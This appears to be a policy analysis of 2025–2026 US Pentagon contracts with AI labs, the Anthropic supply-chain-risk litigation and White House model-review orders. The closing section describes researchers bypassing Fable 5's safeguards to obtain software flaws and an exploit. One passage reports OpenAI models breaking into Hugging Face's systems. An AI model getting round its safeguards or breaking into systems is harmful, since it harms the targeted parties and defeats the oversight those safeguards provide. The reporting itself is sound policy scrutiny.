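The labs also promised "risk forecasting", meaning predictions of the dangers their next models might bring. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest, because a company would be judging the risks of its own product. Her objection carries more weight if the Pentagon cannot check the predictions. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, points out that many military AI systems are proprietary and questions whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor them. It also reports that the Pentagon has sharply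 cut its own testing of major weapons systems. The Pentagon should still ask for these forecasts, because the labs know things about their unreleased models that nobody outside could predict.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, sees evidence in the papers that lab engineers work "in lockstep" with the military on surveillance, targeting and killing. She also notes that the labs agreed to help with "autonomous systems" before they announced limits on autonomous weapons. The papers support her point about how closely the two sides work together. They are weaker evidence about weapons, because "autonomous systems" is one item in a list of areas where the Pentagon hoped to refine the models, next to intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. Most of the detail that would settle the matter is blacked out, including the extra products the Pentagon added to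 its orders as work went on.

According to The Intercept, the prototypes became the basis of tools that the military now uses on its classified networks. Anthropic's Claude, one of the few models available in classified settings before 2026, got there largely through Palantir's Maven software instead. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff. It says the platform has cut many tasks "from months to days" but cites no independent measurement.

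### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Labs train their models to refuse some requests. A model that won't help a stranger plan an attack may also refuse to help an officer compare targets, so the military has a reason to want fewer refusals, much as security teams want a model that will write exploits. But refusals matter more on a classified network than on the open internet, because the lab's staff may never see what users ask there, and refusals don't depend on anyone monitoring the requests.

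Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that, in one of the released papers, an amended version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003, the Pentagon asks for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI's spokesperson says that the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The Pentagon also says that the paper was a draft, and that it released the paper by mistake.

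There are reasons to doubt that account. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003 that day. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the paper with the clause was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. None of this proves that OpenAI agreed to the clause, since the two sides may have signed a later text under the same number. But OpenAI's explanation does confirm that the Pentagon asked for it.

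### Classified networks, February to May 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon set out to move the prototypes onto classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without a contractual ban on certain uses and was excluded from government work as a result. OpenAI signed on 27 February, in a deal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". xAI made an agreement for Grok around the same time, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

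OpenAI's February amendment, which The Intercept obtained, lets the company place engineers inside the military to help staff install and use the system. The engineers can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released their classified-network agreements, so little can be concluded from its absence.

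On 1 May the Pentagon announced the wider group. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) lists Google, SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and the start-up Reflection AI. Some early reports left out Oracle and counted seven companies. The announcement made the change look bigger than it was. OpenAI said its part was the agreement it already had, and Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years. A Pentagon official said some companies had active contracts while others still had to sign formal ones. The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay the companies.

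Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run the secure data centres in which the models operate, as TechSpot explains, and also offer their own AI. OpenAI and SpaceX supply the models underlying their chatbots. Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron models but not its chips. Nemotron is open, so the military can inspect and change it without asking Nvidia. Officials also want American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

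Reflection AI, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, had not released a model when the Pentagon announced its agreement with the company. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the investment firm 1789 Capital backs Reflection and that Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, was the lead partner on that investment. The Bulletin treats this connection as a warning sign of a conflict of interest. Loose contracting rules make that suspicion harder to dispel, because the public cannot see why the Pentagon picked one young company over another.

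Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that it would have been irresponsible to rely on one company, as quoted in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). He said the Pentagon sought several suppliers after learning that its one partner would not accept the working terms the Pentagon wanted.

### Who decides what the military may do with a model

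The Pentagon says it may use a model for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier should not be able to veto military decisions. The May agreements allow "lawful operational use". Officials add that the most feared uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human control, would be illegal anyway, and they ask the companies to trust their oversight. Michael has also called guardrails "negotiable", as long as they fit the government's own values and restrictions.

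OpenAI says its agreement rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. In June 2025 a company official told Breaking Defense that OpenAI's policies prohibited using its technology "for the development or use of weapons", but by March 2026 the stated limit covered only autonomous weapons.

The terms differ from company to company. Nvidia's agreement, according to a person familiar with it, requires use consistent with civil liberties, constitutional rights and the law, which adds little to the Pentagon's existing obligations. Another company's agreement goes further and calls for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The Decoder presumes that the other seven companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the texts of the agreements.

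A limit in a contract is of little use to a lab that can't find out whether the customer has broken it. In April 2026, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work because harmful uses could happen without their knowledge. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI's amendment allows engineers to be placed inside military units, where they might see more. But their task is to make the system work, and if the released papers give them any other task, it is in the amendment's blacked-out oversight section.

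Some of the danger comes from ordinary use that breaks no rule. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI and security, said of the May agreements that people worry about over-reliance on the technology in battle, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). None of the companies' announced limits covers an officer who approves a machine's suggestion too quickly.

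### Public money and private money

The four 2025 contracts have a combined ceiling of $800 million. If the Pentagon spent all of it over two years, each lab would receive $100 million a year. That is about 1% of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed in June 2025, and OpenAI's revenue has since grown several times over.

Total federal AI spending is much larger. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Denford, Dawson and Desouza counted 1,743 new federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 that had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their description. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, which could be worth up to $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounted for 98.9% of that potential value.

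| Sum | Amount | Multiple of the four ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| Four 2025 ceilings together | $800 million | 1 |
| Pentagon money earmarked for nine AI companies in one fiscal year (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) | $5.8 billion | 7 |
| Obligated under federal AI contracts, September 2023 to March 2026 (Denford and colleagues) | $7.2 billion | 9 |
| OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, June 2025 (Breaking Defense) | $10 billion | 12.5 |
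| Potential value of the same federal AI contracts (Denford and colleagues) | $91.8 billion | 115 |
| Forecast of worldwide AI spending in 2026 (Denford and colleagues) | $2.52 trillion | 3,150 |

Denford and colleagues report that obligations have risen by 966% since their previous count, but that count covered about 20 months and the new one about 30. Obligations per month rose roughly sevenfold. A search for the word "AI" also misses some contracts and includes others in which AI is a minor part. The $91.8 billion is the sum of contract ceilings, and agencies had committed about 8% of it.

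Little of the federal money goes directly to frontier labs. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) names Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the largest vendors by contract value. These companies build, run or advise on agencies' systems, and may use a lab's model as one component. The government therefore probably also pays the labs through such companies, though the totals don't show how much.

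Private investment is far larger. At the forecast rate for 2026, the world spends $800 million on AI in less than three hours. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all May suppliers, are among a small group of companies whose capital spending this year totals hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly for data centres. Public research funding is also small by comparison. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) cite an estimate that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, which gives American academics compute and data.

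### What the money buys

The Pentagon has bought access to the best models, the time of people who know how to adapt them, and early information about what the labs are developing, all for a few million dollars. It can pay for fine-tuning on military data, getting a model onto a secure network, and engineers who work alongside users. The labs have been willing to sell at low prices. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). A company charging so little presumably has another goal, such as gaining habitual users or a good position when larger contracts follow.

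The agreements do not pay for training frontier models, which the labs fund with money from customers and investors. The Pentagon therefore has to take roughly the model that labs built for the commercial market and ask for changes, as it did over models refusing requests. With an annual budget close to $1 trillion, the Pentagon has the funds to pay for training, but it chose to buy prototypes. A prototype agreement gives it no say over what a lab trains next.

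The Pentagon may still have some influence over how the labs develop their models. The 2025 agreements allow officials to brief the labs on missions and threats to "inform development / release of technologies", and to give them test data for military tasks. A lab that knows which tests its customer cares about can train its next model to do well on them, at no extra cost to the Pentagon.

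## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Anthropic signed one of the four Pentagon agreements of 2025. In March 2026, after the two sides disagreed about who decides what the armed forces may do with Claude, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Two courts have since reached opposite results on the Pentagon's response, partly because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws.

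### Two limits that Anthropic kept

Much of what outsiders know about the talks comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, models that Anthropic makes for national security staff. The usage policy for Claude Gov was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were in place when a Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

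In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to using Claude for autonomous warfare because he thought it was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He objected to its use for surveillance because, he argued, AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule out the uses that worried him. Better models could remove the first objection, but the second would remain until Congress changed the law.

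Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged drafts by email from December to early March. Lin describes the negotiations as consistently respectful, but two episodes alarmed the Pentagon. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. Media reports that Anthropic put into the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics or Claude's performance. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the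 use.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

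Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" grant the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He also called the company "radical left" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help.

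A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, such an order would today stop SpaceX, a Pentagon supplier, from renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic.

The paperwork followed, beginning with a four-page memorandum on the risk that Michael wrote on 2 March, the next working day. Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the day after. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and banned contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Michael was still negotiating during this time. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached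 an agreement.

### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress passed the older of the two statutes in 2010, when it worried that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attack. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 describe the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), has a similar definition, but the few words that differ decided the two cases.

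| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same; an urgent national security interest allows immediate action |
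| Court | US District Court, Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation, 2 to 1, on 25 September |

### Why Judge Lin voided the first designation

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and issued a final ruling for Anthropic in August. She read section 3252 as a law against hidden sabotage and hacking. On that reading, being stubborn about a contract does not make a supplier a potential adversary, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them.

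She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, can't see what users ask, and can change the model only by training a new one, which the Pentagon tests before use. Government lawyers did not dispute this but argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. The lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

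The procedure was also faulty. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters did not do so. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Government lawyers admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic.

Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process because it gave the company no chance to respond before punishing it. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a firm that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That court required advance notice unless the government could show a particular need for speed.

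However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the second

Lin's ruling did not affect the FASCSA designation, because that challenge had to be heard by the appeals court in Washington. On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court management of the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

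Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He read the statute's word "manipulate" to cover Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks, because that training deliberately affects how the product works. RedState reports that he called such manipulation a "certainty" given the company's restrictions. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because section 3252 concerns an adversary, whereas FASCSA concerns "any person".

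The National Law Review summarises the rest of the opinion. Katsas accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure would do, because checking Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, costly and uncertain. He doubted that the label had hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary termination for the same reasons would have, and noted that the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. On due process, he held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough because the government had to act quickly. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court noted the Iran war began within days of the dispute. That urgency separates Anthropic's case from Hesai's, though the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the product.

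Lin found that the usage policy is purely contractual and that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it in Claude Gov, while Katsas relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model. Both accounts can be true, because training makes Claude refuse some requests regardless of what a contract permits. The Pentagon's legal ground would then be the refusals. Other labs also train their models to refuse requests, so on this reading Hegseth could designate OpenAI or Google if he also found that national security required it.

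Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation, because a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it, here "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces terms the government dislikes, even if the terms are lawful and the contractor acts in good faith. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), Henderson also read the law's history as showing concern about hostile states. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

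The majority is right that Congress chose different words in 2018, and "extract data" appears in the same list with no mention of a bad motive. But "any person" only determines who can pose a risk, and it would include a disloyal American employee on Henderson's reading too. Whether "manipulate" includes openly declared limits is a separate question. The dissent has the stronger argument there, because the majority's reading would cover almost any supplier that controls how its own product works.

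### Whether the government punished speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects criticism of the government, including criticism by companies. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and of cloaking itself in "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown when Anthropic began to behave in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government punished the company one day after Amodei's public refusal.

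Government lawyers replied that the government would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin disagreed, partly because the lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what its contract allowed, and accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed that risk. She also noted that the Pentagon had worked under the same limits for two years. In court she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

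Katsas found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion. He concluded that the cause was Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, because the Pentagon had done business with the company through years of public argument about AI safety and had kept negotiating after Amodei published new essays. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the continued talks, that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and then quietly sign a deal.

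The two judges reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed the posts of 27 February, with their insults and their ban on all commerce, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the FASCSA order. The timing gives Katsas some support, since the punishment came on the day a contract deadline expired. But Michael listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the things that had raised the risk, which makes it hard to believe that speech played no part.

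### What is in force

The FASCSA designation is in force. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it does not bar other federal agencies from buying it. Lin's ruling voids the section 3252 designation, stops agencies from carrying out Trump's government-wide ban, and blocks Hegseth's ban on commerce with military contractors. The National Law Review reported in October that her injunction was permanent and that nothing further had happened in that case.

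On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (a rehearing en banc). It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, Law360, 2026).

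Courts seldom grant such requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the odds are better here because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided when he wrote on 20 November.

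An appeals court's judgment takes effect when the court issues a document called the mandate, which it normally withholds while a rehearing request is pending. This delay makes little difference to Anthropic because no court has suspended the FASCSA designation. The designation already binds the Pentagon's contractors and would continue to bind them during a rehearing unless the judges paused it.

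### Contractors, revenue and the share sale

Contractors have to find out whether they use Claude in Pentagon work, report any use, and stop using it if the Pentagon tells them to. The standard clause covers use "as part of the performance of the contract", and it is unclear how far that extends. The National Law Review asks whether it would cover an accounting tool that runs on Claude, or a program shared by people who work on the contract and people who don't. Some contractors may remove all of Anthropic's products to avoid having to work out which uses are covered.

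Suppliers in other fields also have reason to worry. CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling has widened the meaning of supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of where they stand. Lawyers have given the example of a software company that could "deny" the government access because it can cut off customers for not paying. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises the case of a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

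Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of bans would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It said more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These are the company's own figures, and no court has awarded damages. Lin's injunction stopped the widest bans after a month, so nobody knows whether the larger losses would have followed.

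The narrower ban has not kept investors away. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock-market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares closed that day at $97.17. Michael said on television the next morning that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, and the shares were then at about $87.63 in early trading, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The price had already fallen far from its first-day high of $115.10, so his remarks may have had little to do with the drop.

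### How much the government still uses Claude

The Pentagon continued to use Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Its 180-day deadline expired in early September. That month, according to Constantin, Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Asked in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said it did not use it for war activities or its supply chain, but he did not rule out other uses.

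He also said Anthropic's terms prohibit "weapons development". RedState, which generally sides with the administration, reports that Anthropic had allowed it, along with offensive cyber operations.

Other agencies moved closer to Anthropic during the same months. In April, Amodei discussed collaborating on Mythos with senior White House staff, and news reports around then said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and repair software flaws. Lin thought these dealings were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The dealings fit better with the Pentagon's narrower complaint that it can't depend on a supplier who limits military uses, because finding software flaws was never in dispute.

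### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know beforehand what it will do. If the maker has trained a model to refuse some tasks, the commander may discover a refusal at a critical point in the operation. Nobody can determine a model's limits by inspecting its weights, the way an engineer reads a part's tolerances off a drawing. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of constrained models that shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Michael's account of the December meeting, in which officers would have to phone a company for permission, describes the same problem.

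The argument also concerns democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a kind of surveillance, but neither can replace Anthropic's management. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that courts should review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects when a supplier that the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

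All of this supports the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never contested. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The designation adds an order to third parties. Pentagon lawyers said they needed it because Claude might otherwise return to the Pentagon inside a subcontractor's product, a reasonable concern when companies build one model into many programs. Lin answered that Michael never raised this concern in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors.

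The argument for Anthropic is that such an order gives the Pentagon more bargaining power than an ordinary customer has. An ordinary customer who dislikes a contract can only walk away, while the Pentagon can also tell its suppliers to stop using the product. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it can do so without having to show that the company was hostile or deceitful. The Pentagon had committed about $2 million to Anthropic when it signed the 2025 agreement, while the company put its possible losses from the full bans at several billion dollars. A lab facing that risk has a strong reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon proposes. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it.

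Anthropic also argues in its petition for rehearing that American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The eight companies that signed up for classified work in May accepted "lawful operational use". Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's treatment influenced them, since some may have wanted the business on those terms anyway.

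Trump's June memorandum bans both remote shut-off of a model and unapproved changes to it. The Pentagon could have put the same ban in a contract to address the fear that a supplier might switch off or secretly alter a model in use, without an order to the rest of the industry. That would not resolve the Pentagon's demand to use models for all lawful purposes. For that, a lab and the Pentagon still have to agree, or Congress has to decide which uses of AI in surveillance and war are lawful.

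## US orders and requests in 2026: model access, pre-release review and cryptography

The Pentagon had leverage over Anthropic as a customer. In June 2026, other parts of the US government began to direct AI labs without buying anything from them. President Trump set up a voluntary review of new models, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. In December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly asked both labs to pause some of their research.

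### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April alarmed officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of it concerns cyber defence. For example, he told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

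In section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which covers the labs, Trump gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Because the test is classified, a lab can't look up the threshold, though officials may share assessments with developers.

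The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the labs. A participating lab can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. If the model is covered, the lab gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the lab and the government choose together. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, so the public could wait longer, though news reports often described the 30 days as a period before public release.

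Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The clause reassured companies, but it limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that other laws give government departments, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Before the order, OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered for government testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had later made similar agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The order added a secret threshold and a government role in choosing a model's first customers. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that Trump set no criteria for choosing those customers. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute,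 a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but warned that officials could "weaponize" so much discretion against a company they were fighting with, such as Anthropic.

### What the May draft had asked

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May in front of technology executives. Under that draft, the government would have used several layers of review to determine which models were covered and then assess them before release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access* (2026). The government would have had access for 90 days. An even earlier draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

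Trump cancelled the ceremony because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Mondaq describes the cut from 90 days to 30 as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

### A framework kept from the public

The framework was due on 1 August. On 4 August officials reviewed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the White House decided not to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Officials finalised the framework in August,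 and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. It defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". In September people in the industry still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. One of them told Axios for *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. Large labs can manage because they talk to officials constantly, but smaller labs have more trouble finding out whether the rules apply to them.

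Officials left open-weight models out of the Trump administration's AI framework. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. It depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and Chinese labs have little reason to care about that. But the exclusion also seems to cover American open-weight models.

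In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic then reported similar incidents. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord, partly in response to these events. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

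### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

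Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

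The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. They had found a way to bypass the safeguards and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

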